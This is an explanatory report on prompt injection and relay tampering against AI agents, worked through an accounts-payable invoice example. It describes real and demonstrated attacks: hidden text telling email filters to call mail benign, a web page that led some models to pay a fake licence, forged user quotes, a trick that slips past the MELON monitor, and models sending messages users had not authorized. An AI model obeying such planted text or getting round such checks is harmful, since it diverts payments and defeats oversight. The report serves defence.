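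Attackers also plant text that has nothing to do with the task. In many email filters, the model's output is a label that marks a message as malicious or harmless. Bertiger and Wescott, researchers at Sublime, found a fake cloud-storage notice with the text of a real Adidas newsletter hidden inside, and a fake health-insurance email with a passage from a romance novel. Neither passage contained instructions for the filter. The senders apparently hoped that enough harmless prose would make the whole message look harmless.

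Sublime's filter caught both. Wescott told IT Brew, "We did not see it work", but had seen a few dozen different examples in the week of the interview. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a more direct attempt, a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with hidden instructions for the scanner to label it benign. These attempts don't target invoice agents, but a wrong label would let the email reach an agent's inbox.

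Scholten and Filar (2026) report in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that, by June 2026, almost all the prompt injection Sublime was seeing in real email was aimed at filters. The October campaign, which tried to make an agent act, was therefore unusual for its time.

An agent can't just ignore such statements, because suppliers do sometimes change banks. If a sentence says that Harlow has a new account, the agent can't tell from the wording whether Harlow or a fraudster wrote it. The list of entry points therefore has to cover every place where the agent picks up a fact, including those where a command would look absurd.

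### What attackers and site owners plant on the web

An invoice agent may go online to look up a supplier or work out why a payment failed. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site that targeted software-writing agents during similar searches. The site imitated the documentation for a programming library, and its owner had filled it with search terms so that it would rank highly. In text positioned off the screen, the owner claimed that an error would go away once the agent bought a $3 licence. The owner repeated the claim in the structured data that sites provide for search engines.

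Zscaler, which sells web security, built an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and sent it to the site in a sandbox with no real money. It tested 26 models this way, and 4 of them paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The site presented the payment as a step in the agent's task, so a model could pay without any apparent conflict with the user's request.

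The site was a real attempt at fraud, but there is no good evidence that an agent outside the sandbox ever paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects it came from earlier scams. The site also displayed its payment options to human developers. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, reports "financial losses" in a summary marked as AI-generated. Zscaler's findings do not support the claim of losses.

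The small price may have been deliberate. Zscaler's Amit Banker suggested in SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* that payments of $1 to $5 would fall within most agents' spending limits and would not set off fraud alerts. If so, agents would need a limit on total daily spending as well as on each payment.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large count of such pages, which gives an idea of how likely an agent is to come across one. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. That half covered 1.2 billion page addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). News articles and tutorials also contain these phrases, so two reviewers sorted the matches by hand, judging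 similar ones in groups.

This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages (about one page in 124,000) and 285 hosts (about one in 87,000). Cases from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 87% of these injections were invisible to a person visiting the page.

Most of the people who planted these injections had aims other than theft. In the Common Crawl data, the site's own operator was responsible for 81% of them. More than half of the injections were meant to make a model produce garbage, and about 4,100 were meant to protect personal data or copyrighted text from automated collection. About 1,500 more promoted a product, source or person. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets, and none of the study's six broad categories covers payments.

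The study also found that 99% of the injections tried to replace the model's task outright, but the researchers had searched for phrases that do this. A page that simply gave the wrong bank account for Harlow would not have matched. Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound for explicit text, and it also leaves out pages behind a login, images and most text in languages other than English. They cite a Google analysis in which malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, so the number of injections has probably grown since their snapshot.

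To see whether the injections worked, they chose 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarize the pages, giving each page in four formats. That made 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted text in about 1.6% of them, but the format made a large difference:

| What the model received | Followed the planted text | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text with the HTML removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
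| Snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Complete response from the site, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The last two formats seem safe partly because the model often failed on pages that were too long for it. The snapshot had few failures, however, and still did much better than plain text. Khodayari and colleagues think plain text did worse because removing the HTML also removes the signs that a sentence was hidden. The plain-text figure may be too low, because many injections on the web are in headers, which a plain-text copy leaves out, so some of the 100 may never have reached the model in that format.

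Software that turns an emailed invoice into plain text for an agent removes the same signs. With small models, the success rate on plain text was 8%. In six runs, the model flagged the planted text but still followed it.

None of these runs involved an agent with tools, and disrupting a summary is easier than turning it into a payment. Zscaler's 4 in 26 came from a single site that suited its agent's task. Neither figure can be used as an estimate of how often an invoice agent would fail.

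### Notes that the agent keeps

Outsiders can also plant text in an agent's stored notes, and companies already do this for marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported on websites with a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. On some sites, the prompt also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first in future. Microsoft found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

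The button puts these prompts where the user normally types, not in a document that the assistant is reading. A defence that trusts the user and distrusts documents would therefore treat the company's words as the user's own.

Microsoft counted attempts, so its figure does not show how often an assistant's later advice changed. The companies wanted better publicity, but a dishonest supplier could use the same method. Suppose a buyer at the manufacturer clicks such a button on a packaging company's site in March. In June, the buyer asks the assistant to compare three quotes, and it favours that company because of a note the buyer never wrote. All three quotes could be honest, so someone checking only them would find nothing wrong.

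An inventory of entry points therefore has to record which runs can write to memory as well as which can read it. If the invoice agent can save notes while it has an outsider's email open, the inventory has to include memory as a place where that outsider can write.

### Few confirmed losses so far

No one has shown that a business lost money in any of these cases because its agent followed planted text. The bunq and Forcepoint attacks were demonstrations, while the October invoices, the fake licence site and the hidden newsletters were real attempts with no confirmed victim. In May 2026, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026) reported only a handful of confirmed prompt injection victims.

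Sublime, Forcepoint, Zscaler, Blue41, Barracuda, Darktrace and Microsoft all sell defences against such attacks, which gives them a reason to publicize every attempt. This incentive makes Darktrace's low number more believable, since a higher one would have helped its sales. The web count by Khodayari and colleagues does not come from a vendor, but it covers public pages, not the mailboxes where invoices arrive.

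The true number could still be higher than the confirmed one, because a company that pays a fake invoice will probably record it as ordinary invoice fraud and may never check whether an agent forwarded it. Criminals also appear to expect the method to make money. According to eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Proofpoint found sellers advertising tools for it in July 2026, with some services starting at about $150 a month.

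A company's loss estimate starts with the number of attacked invoices it expects in a year, and there are too few published cases to estimate that number. The company can get a better idea by searching several months of its own email and attachments for hidden text. That search will miss false statements made in visible text, so the company should also count the fake invoices and false bank account changes that its staff have already caught.

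## Screening content and training models to resist planted instructions

A company can remove hidden text from an email before the model reads it, mark or delete anything else that looks suspicious, and choose a model whose developer has trained it to ignore planted instructions. These defences stop most crude attacks, and some cost almost nothing. They are much less effective against an attacker who tests wording on them first, or against a false statement that would be acceptable if it were true.

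### Cleaning the text

Cleaning narrows the gap between what a clerk sees and what the model receives. The simplest step is to delete characters that fonts do not draw, which takes a few lines of code and would have removed the hidden instruction in the October 2026 invoice campaign.

Using the same invisible characters as an alarm is harder than deleting them. Microsoft's first filter flagged every email that contained one, so it kept catching legitimate messages with the English, Scottish or Welsh flag emoji, which contain these characters. Microsoft made an exception for the three flags, but most of the remaining hits were also harmless, such as test messages forwarded by researchers. The exception matters if a hit blocks a payment, but a company that only deletes the characters barely needs it, because deletion turns a Welsh flag into a plain black one and leaves the rest of the invoice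 unchanged.

Spammers have long used other invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces and soft hyphens, to break up words, and Microsoft advises removing such characters before any keyword check. But Persian spelling uses one of them, the zero-width non-joiner, so deleting it everywhere would damage some suppliers' names.

Character filters can't catch white text on a white background, because the characters are ordinary. Software can instead render the email as a picture, read the picture with optical character recognition (OCR) and compare the result with the text extracted from the file. If the extracted text has a sentence that the picture lacks, the software can delete the sentence or hold the email. Microsoft's mail filter can already read messages from a picture. OCR takes time and sometimes misreads a digit, so it is better for finding extra text than for supplying an account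 number. The comparison will also cause some false alarms, because many newsletters contain a hidden preview line.

Cleaning does not remove text in plain view, such as the forged exchange between a chief executive and ServiceNow. Ordinary mail filtering may stop some emails that carry such text. In the campaign that split words like "funding" with invisible characters, Microsoft flagged over 99% of the messages through checks that did not depend on those characters, such as sender and link reputation.

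### Marking outside text and repeating the request

Spotlighting puts markers around each tool result and tells the model to treat everything between them as data. The sandwich defence repeats the user's request after each result. In the accounts-payable example, the text of Harlow's PDF would sit between markers, and the clerk's request to pay the new invoices from the accounts on file would appear again after it, so the model would read the clerk's words last.

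Both methods add a few tokens to each round and need no second model. They also delete nothing, so they can't lose part of a genuine invoice. However, they work only if the model respects the markers or the repeated request, and a passage's style can influence the model more than its label does.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried both defences on AgentDojo. With the benchmark's stock attacks, the attack success rate (the share of attacked runs in which the harmful action occurs) was as low as 1%. They then found wording that worked. One text beat the sandwich defence by claiming that company policy required a "credential validation" before the agent could continue with the user's request. The first step of this validation was to invite a stranger to the company's Slack. Repeating the request doesn't help here, because the invitation is presented as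 part of carrying out the request.

### Detecting and removing injections

A detector is usually a small language model trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. It gives each text a score, and the software blocks anything above a chosen threshold. The detector takes little compute and works with any main model, but it recognizes attacks only by their resemblance to past ones. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more genuine mail.

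*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested this signal with 4,200 pairs of work emails. The emails in each pair differed by one clause. In one pair, a colleague sends a draft supplier agreement. One version says company rules have "pre-authorized" the assistant to send acknowledgments, and the other says only that an automated reply would be fine. Meta's two Prompt Guard detectors scored every email for suspiciousness. One detector scored a random email claiming authority higher than a random neutral one 43% of the time, and the other did so 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

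The test is a little unfair to the detectors because their makers trained them to recognize phrases like "ignore all instructions", which neither version contains. But a better detector of the same kind would have the same problem, because it would receive only the email, and whether the claim is false depends on what the user has authorized.

Removal methods try to cut out the planted text so the agent can continue with the rest. The isolator in DRIFT, a defence that also checks tool calls against a plan, uses a language model to mask instructions in a tool result that conflict with the user's request. PromptArmor uses a language model to find injected text, then deletes it. Both need an extra model call for each result, and the model doing the removal has to read the attack, so the attack may work on it too. They can also remove something the agent needs, since a genuine invoice contains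 instructions about how to pay. Zhang and colleagues at Amazon found that removal worked better against planted instructions than against false statements of fact.

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether outside content is influencing an agent's actions, rather than searching for suspicious wording. Each time a tool returns something, the software saves the agent's state and re-runs the next step with a cleaned version of the outside content, without carrying out any action. If the agent no longer proposes the same action, the outside content was probably causing it. The software then removes the instructions from that content, keeps the evidence and lets the agent revise its action.

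No attack succeeded in their main AgentDojo tests, which covered three models and three types of attack. The agents completed 76% of their tasks while under attack, and false-alarm rates ranged from 2.06% to 5.15%. The method needs several extra model runs after each tool result. If those false-alarm rates carried over to a manufacturer with 9,900 genuine invoices a year, the software would interfere with about 200 to 510 of them. It is unclear how the method would treat a false account number in an invoice, which looks like evidence rather than an instruction.

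### Training for resistance

Developers can also train the model to resist planted instructions. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which the model learns to put the developer's instructions above the user's and both above anything in a tool result. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that such training reduces the risk without eliminating it, and notes that most of the evidence comes from standalone models rather than deployed agents.

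StruQ, also from 2024, puts instructions and data in separate fields and trains the model on examples with commands planted in the data field. For each attacked prompt, SecAlign trains the model to prefer an answer that ignores the planted command over one that obeys it. Meta SecAlign, a later version, reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's stock attacks to 2%.

This training can make an agent more likely to take actions the user didn't request. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Meta SecAlign with the Llama model it was built from. In their test, the user asked only for a summary of some emails, so the agent should have sent nothing. Llama sent an email 54% of the time when the incoming message claimed authority and 50% of the time when it was neutral. For SecAlign, the rates were 88% and 85%. The training may have taught the model to resist the usual wording of attacks but nothing about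 what the user had allowed.

In another test with 4,300 attacks written by people, neither model sent anything. But when asked to report suspicious content, Llama flagged 90% of the attacks and SecAlign only 55%. A finance department would want those reports, since the same fraudster may also be writing to its clerks. Both results come from one fairly old open model, so newer ones may not have the same problem.

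### How well current models resist

Developers now publish prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February figures for Claude Opus 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) took the June figures for Claude Fable 5 from its system card, and Cross (2026) reported OpenAI's October score for GPT-6 Sol in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

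| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding agent, 200 attempts, no extra safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent using a graphical interface, one attempt, no extra safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same agent, within 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding agent, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
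| Claude Fable 5 | The same coding test | 0.41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87% |

The type of agent and the number of attempts matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 never failed as a coding agent, but it failed most of the time when it used a graphical interface and the attacker kept trying. An invoice agent that clicks through a bank's website is closer to the second case.

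The graphical-interface figures also show that attempts are not independent. If each attempt had a separate 17.8% chance of success, the overall success rate would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. Reaching that rate took up to 200 attempts, so some scenarios must have been easy to break and others very hard. A company can't tell from the average which kind its own workflow is.

GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap in the previous generation. Suppliers never talk to the invoice agent directly, so the lower score applies. At that rate, 100 attacked invoices a year would lead to about three changed actions before any later check, if real attacks resemble OpenAI's test.

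Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes it as the company's most robust so far on an outside benchmark of indirect injection. The card also reports that the model somewhat more readily accepts claims of authorization it can't verify than Claude Opus 5 does. This finding comes from a general audit of behaviour, not an injection test, but a planted instruction could include such a claim, for example "the chief executive has already approved this". Anthropic released the successor, Fable 5.2, in November 2026.

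PromptArmor, a company that shares its name with the removal method, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark of attacks on business workflows is the only one known to have produced a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in saying so. If the claim is right, the other benchmarks no longer find this model's weaknesses, and a perfect score on them is little evidence that it can resist attacks.

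### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of the low failure rates for published defences come from tests on fixed collections of attacks, but a real attacker who fails can try something else. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against attackers who adapt in this way.

Their automated attacks ran in a loop. A program proposed several wordings, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the best wordings to write the next batch. Some versions used the model's internal calculations, some trained a second model to write attacks, and some made random changes and kept what worked. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 human participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to break it, and they counted the defence as broken if any attack got through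 reliably.

Some of the 12 were meant to stop users from extracting forbidden content. The results for defences against prompt injection were as follows.

| Defence | Signal it relies on | Attack success rate after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers in the context | Above 95% |
| Sandwich | Repeated user request | Above 95% |
| Protect AI and Prompt Guard detectors | Resemblance to known attacks | Above 90% |
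| Model Armor, Google's detector | Not public | Above 90% |
| PIGuard detector | Resemblance to known attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Tool calls that recur under a different request | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| Meta SecAlign | Training on example attacks | 96% |
| StruQ | Training on example attacks | 100% of the cases tested |

The rates come from different tasks, so comparing them doesn't show which defence works best. In the StruQ test, for instance, the attacker only had to make the model print a fixed phrase.

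An attacker can evade the MELON defence by exploiting how it works. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarize the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call must have come from the planted text. One attack succeeded by adding a note to the planted text that told automated systems to ignore its instructions if they were only summarizing. The agent then didn't repeat the tool call in the second run, so MELON didn't flag it.

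On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

These attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking detectors, could see the confidence score after each try. An invoice fraudster usually lacks these advantages. A fraudster who emails the manufacturer normally learns only whether the money arrives, but one who guesses which product the manufacturer uses may be able to buy it and test attacks on it first. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defense because they block unsophisticated attacks, and most attacks that companies have found in real email have been unsophisticated.

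Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian showed in 2026 that rehearsing an attack can take little effort. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write emails meant to make an assistant running on the same model send a message the user had not authorized. The attacking model knew the assistant's standing instructions, got feedback after each failure and had three series of up to 15 tries. Across 150 scenarios, the success rate rose from 0.67% with untuned emails to 96.7%. The first email succeeded 61% of the time.

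The most common trick was to invent an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email thread. In one example, the assistant correctly called the untuned email a prompt injection, but when the email included the forged quote, it took the instruction as something the user had "explicitly stated". The best emails also worked on other companies' models with no further tuning, with success rates of 63% on GPT-5.4 and 93% on Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models may resist better, but an attacker evidently doesn't need to know which model the target uses.

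*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition that set a more realistic limit on attackers, with text planted only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in a message or a review. The organizers worked with the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta to build 41 scenarios, some of them in finance. In every scenario, the user would clearly not want the harmful action. Accounts-payable staff often have the harder task of deciding whether an email is genuine.

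### Claims the agent cannot check

The manufacturer receives an email from Harlow's address about a change of bank. Harlow may have sent it, or a fraudster who has taken over Harlow's mailbox may have sent the same words. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no amount of training can help a model distinguish the two cases if it sees only the email.

The proof is short. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent accepts the new account. It receives identical information in both cases, so $q$ has to be the same in both. The fraud then succeeds with probability $q$, and the agent refuses the genuine change with probability $1-q$:

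$$q + (1 - q) = 1$$

Reducing either error increases the other by the same amount. An earlier proof, by Pant, Lohani and Kumar, concerned models that can't reliably tell whose text they are reading. This proof would apply even to a model that could always tell, because the email really does come from Harlow's address.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether it is right to pass on information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the terms on which people share it. They judge an agent's actions by the same factors. An attacker can lie about any of these, for example by forging the user's consent. An attacker can also leave them unchanged and try to influence the agent's judgement, for example by writing that an important client will leave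 unless somebody confirms a meeting today. If that claim is true, the agent should confirm the meeting.

They concede that the proof applies only where two such indistinguishable cases exist, which depends on what the agent can verify. They expect such cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

A company can avoid much of the problem by deciding which claims its agent may act on. If finance has ruled that only the supplier record determines the account, the agent handles both Harlow emails the same way. It pays the account on file and passes the request to a clerk, who phones Harlow on a number the company already has. This delays the genuine change by a day and stops the fraud. The agent never has to tell the two emails apart, and the call gives the clerk evidence that someone who controls only the mailbox can't fake.

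Every request in the Amazon benchmark by Zhang and colleagues names the source that settles the disputed decision. Attacks still succeeded in 17% of runs without a defence, so telling a model which source to trust does not ensure that it follows that source.

Explicit limits do help. In another test by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, which involved no attacker, a colleague's email asked the model to do a task the user had authorized and to send an outsider a message the user had not authorized. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside communication needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never sent it, and GPT-5.2 sent it in 12% of cases. A company that wants to prevent all unauthorized messages from every model has to enforce the limit in software.

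Some decisions can't be checked against any record. If a customer says that a vase arrived broken and nobody else saw the parcel, a refund agent has only the customer's word, as a person would. The company can cap the refund or ask for a photo, but it will still refund some false claims or turn away some honest customers.

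## Checking that the model and its answer have not been tampered with

Even if the manufacturer has cleaned Harlow's invoice and the model has returned the right account number, somebody may be able to change that answer on its way from the model provider's servers to the agent. OWASP's 2023 list calls this an output integrity attack. Somebody may also have tampered with the model itself, long before the manufacturer started using it.

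### Why encryption doesn't protect the answer

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, write a model's answer as

$$r = (x, c),$$

where $x$ is the text that a person reads and $c$ is the tool call that the agent carries out. When the agent pays Harlow, $x$ might be "The invoice matches the order", and $c$ is the `schedule_payment` line with the account ending in 4471. The agent acts only on $c$. If a different call $c'$ arrives with an account ending in 9026, the agent carries it out just as readily, as long as the format is valid.

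On a direct connection, Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard encryption for web traffic, prevents this because only the two ends of the connection can read a message or change it unnoticed. But a relay is one of the ends. The provider encrypts $r$ and sends it to the relay, which decrypts it, encrypts it again and sends it to the agent. The relay has to read messages to do its job, for example to find out which model a request is for.

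The relay can replace $c$ with $c'$ after decrypting the message and before encrypting it again. The second connection then protects $c'$ on its way to the agent. Both connections pass every check, and no encryption has been broken. TLS guarantees that the agent receives what the relay sent, but it can't show whether the relay changed the message. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* adds that a request may pass through several relays and that the client usually knows only the first.

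Companies use relays for ordinary reasons, such as keeping all their model accounts, budgets and logs in one place. Luo and colleagues looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large relay service. Of the 25 where a choice of connection was relevant, mostly agents, 23 let users choose their own. So most agents can run behind a relay, but this doesn't show that most companies run them that way.

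### Relays that tampered with answers

The best evidence that relays tamper with answers in practice comes from *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, April 2026). The researchers tested 428 relays, 28 paid and 400 free. Nine, including one paid relay, inserted malicious code into answers. Seventeen used Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted in the traffic as bait, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. Two relays tampered only under certain conditions, so a short trial can't show that a relay is safe.

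Nine in 428 is about 2%, but that isn't the rate for gateways in general. The researchers bought the paid relays on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese marketplaces, and from Shopify shops. They collected the free ones, which made up 93% of the sample, from public communities. People use these sources for cheap or free access. A gateway that a company runs itself, or buys under contract from a large vendor, could easily be safer.

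In a study from November, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays from a more respectable part of the market. These relays had public prices and an English interface, and took credit cards or PayPal. The researchers found no confirmed case of injected code in 3,332 answers. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, since even if 2% of such relays were malicious, a sample of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. The researchers also sent only single requests about code and software setup, which might not have triggered an attack aimed at working agents.

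Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. None did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, and the cause is unknown. An agent should discard any tool call it didn't ask for, which takes one line of code.

An honest relay can also pass requests to a dishonest one. Liu and colleagues set up badly secured relays as decoys, and strangers began sending other people's traffic through them. That traffic exposed 99 credentials and included 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running without anyone approving its actions.

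### Hijacked gateways

A company that runs its own gateway no longer has to trust a reseller, but it must protect the gateway from intruders. LiteLLM is the most popular open-source gateway and connects applications to more than 100 models. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three flaws that together let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code on the gateway's server. Obsidian reported the flaws in February 2026, and a version released on 25 April fixed them all.

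Obsidian then demonstrated an attack on a developer who was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through the hijacked gateway, in a mode where software approves each tool call. When the developer typed "hello", the gateway replaced the model's answer with a forged tool call. Claude Code ran it, which gave the attacker control of the developer's computer. As The Hacker News (2026) notes, this is not prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't have to change the model's behavior.

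Obsidian's attack was a demonstration, but many real gateways are easier to enter than the one it targeted. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways that anyone could reach over the internet. Nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key.

An attacker can also tamper with the gateway software before a company installs it. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's own release system published a compromised version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the compromise to a master key that somebody had put in a public code repository in May. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that LiteLLM noticed that month and removed the file containing the key, but never cancelled the key. The compromised version was on the main Python package site for about two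 hours, and users downloaded it about 49,000 times.

That version stole credentials. The confirmed cases of rewritten answers are still the nine relays that Liu and colleagues found, which inserted code. None of these sources describes a real company losing money because somebody changed a payment in transit.

A company that waits a few days before installing new LiteLLM releases would have avoided the bad one in October, but it would also have left the February flaws unfixed for longer. One solution is to install security fixes immediately and delay all other updates. The manufacturer should also keep its gateway off the public internet, replace the default keys and give very few people administrator rights.

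### How well rewritten tool calls work

Luo and colleagues ran their own relay and used it to rewrite tool calls from five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Two of their three tests involved programming. In one, agents fixed real bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark in Django, a framework for building websites. In the other, they solved exercises from the APPS collection. In both tests, the relay changed the code so that it still worked but had a security weakness. The third test, Agent Security Bench (ASB), covers agents in ten jobs.

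| Test | Rewriting succeeded in | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Django | 69.0% of runs | 10.5% of runs had the weakness with no attack |
| APPS | 99.7% of solutions that passed the public tests | 0% with no attack |
| ASB | 89.1% of tasks | 42.6% for direct prompt injection |

The APPS figure excludes solutions that failed the public tests. As a share of all tasks, it is 72.6%. The Django figure comes from about 60 runs on 12 bugs, which the researchers chose because they could reliably force an edit there. The paper's introduction describes the 69.0% as cases where the public tests still passed, but those tests passed in only 51.7% of runs, so at most 51.7% of runs can have met both conditions.

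The gap between 89.1% and 42.6% on ASB is also less informative than it looks, because prompt injection has to persuade the model and rewriting skips that step. Luo and colleagues make this point themselves.

Defences against planted text hardly helped. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the relay's rewriting succeeded 81.2% of the time. Putting markers around tool results lowered that to 79.9%, and repeating the user's request didn't lower it at all. Both methods act on what the model reads, but the relay changes the output after the model has finished. Detectors that inspected the rewritten code caught at most 30% of the changes on APPS, because the new code was valid and plausible.

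Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, put Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode behind a tampering relay and tried 400 hand-made attacks. Without added safeguards, none of the four agents stopped any of the attacks. A list of permitted commands helped somewhat, as did a second model that reviewed each answer. A company that relies on such a reviewer should connect to it without going through the same relay, which could otherwise rewrite the reviewer's answers too.

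Nobody in these studies tried to divert an invoice payment. Doing so is probably easier than weakening a Django patch, because the attacker has to change only one account number in one call.

### Having the provider sign the tool call

Luo and colleagues propose a fix called sign-c, which uses digital signatures. The provider signs with a private key that only it has, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. An email system called DKIM has used the same idea for years to show that a message came from the domain it names.

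For the Harlow payment, it works like this:

1. A small program next to the agent, called a shim, signs the agent's request $q$, keeps a copy and sends it out through the relay.
2. A signing program at the provider checks the request and passes it to the model, which returns $r = (x, c)$.
3. The signing program reduces $c$ to a standard form $\kappa(c)$, which contains each tool call in order (its identifier, name and values) and the reason the model stopped.
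4. It then signs a short record $b$ and sends the signature $\sigma$ along with the answer.
5. The relay forwards everything to the shim, which checks the signature before the agent can act.

The record is

$$b = \langle s,\; t,\; H(\kappa(q)),\; H(\kappa(c)) \rangle.$$

Here $s$ is the session and $t$ the turn within it. $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same one. If the shim receives a tool call $c'$, it lets the agent act only if

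$$\mathrm{Vrfy}_{pk}(b, \sigma) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad b = \langle s,\; t,\; H(\kappa(q)),\; H(\kappa(c')) \rangle.$$

The first condition holds if the provider signed $b$, which the shim checks with the public key $pk$. The second holds if $b$ matches the request the shim sent and the call it received. If the relay changed the account from 4471 to 9026, the fingerprints of $c$ and $c'$ differ and the shim rejects the answer.

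The other parts of $b$ prevent less obvious attacks. Without the session and turn, a relay could save last week's signed $8,000 payment to the haulage firm and send it again. Without the fingerprint of the request, the relay could send the model a different invoice and return the properly signed answer to that invoice.

The standard form is needed because honest relays reorder a message's fields and change its spacing, which would always invalidate a signature over the exact characters. Under sign-c, the signature becomes invalid only if what the agent will do changes.

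A dishonest relay could also delete the signature and make it look as if the provider doesn't sign its answers. To prevent this, the shim needs advance confirmation that answers on this route are signed, along with the public key for checking them. It can get both directly from the provider's website, or the company can build them in when it installs the shim. The relay could still withhold an answer, but the company would notice that as an outage.

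In the tests, sign-c rejected every rewritten answer and accepted all 694 untouched ones. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167%, to a model response time of about 17.8 seconds. Even with no errors in 694, the true rate of wrongly rejecting untouched answers could still be about 0.4%. The tests of honest reformatting covered only field order and spacing, not translation between providers' formats, which is a large part of what gateways like LiteLLM do.

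The bigger obstacle is that the provider has to take part. Luo and colleagues ran the signing program themselves, on their own relay. When Liu and colleagues published in April 2026, no provider offered such protection between the model and the client. A provider would need only a key pair, a published policy and one signature per answer, so a large customer could reasonably ask for it in a contract.

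The signature also doesn't cover $x$, the text for people, so a relay could alter the summary that the clerk reads without invalidating the signature. A relay could also change a score or label that the model returns as ordinary text, for example from "high risk" to "low risk". A company can avoid this by having the model return scores and labels as tool calls.

### A signature shows origin, not truth

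If planted text in an invoice leads the model to choose a fraudster's account, the provider signs a tool call containing that account. The shim correctly accepts the call because it matches what the model returned. A tool call in which the model garbled a digit, or one from a backdoored model, would also get a valid signature. The signature also does not show that anybody authorised the payment, which is the purpose of a signed payment mandate.

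Staff may read "verified" on a payment screen as "correct". A label such as "unchanged since it left the model" would be clumsier but accurate. The signature is still useful after an incident because it lets investigators rule out the relay and look at the invoice and the model instead.

### Direct connections and attested hardware

The simplest alternative is to remove the relay. If the accounts-payable agent uses one model from one provider, it can connect directly today at no extra cost. The company gives up central budgets and easy switching between providers, but an invoice agent may not need them. It can keep the relay for chatbots and other uses where a changed answer would do little harm. It should also check whether its own network decrypts outgoing traffic for inspection, because the inspection system is then a relay too.

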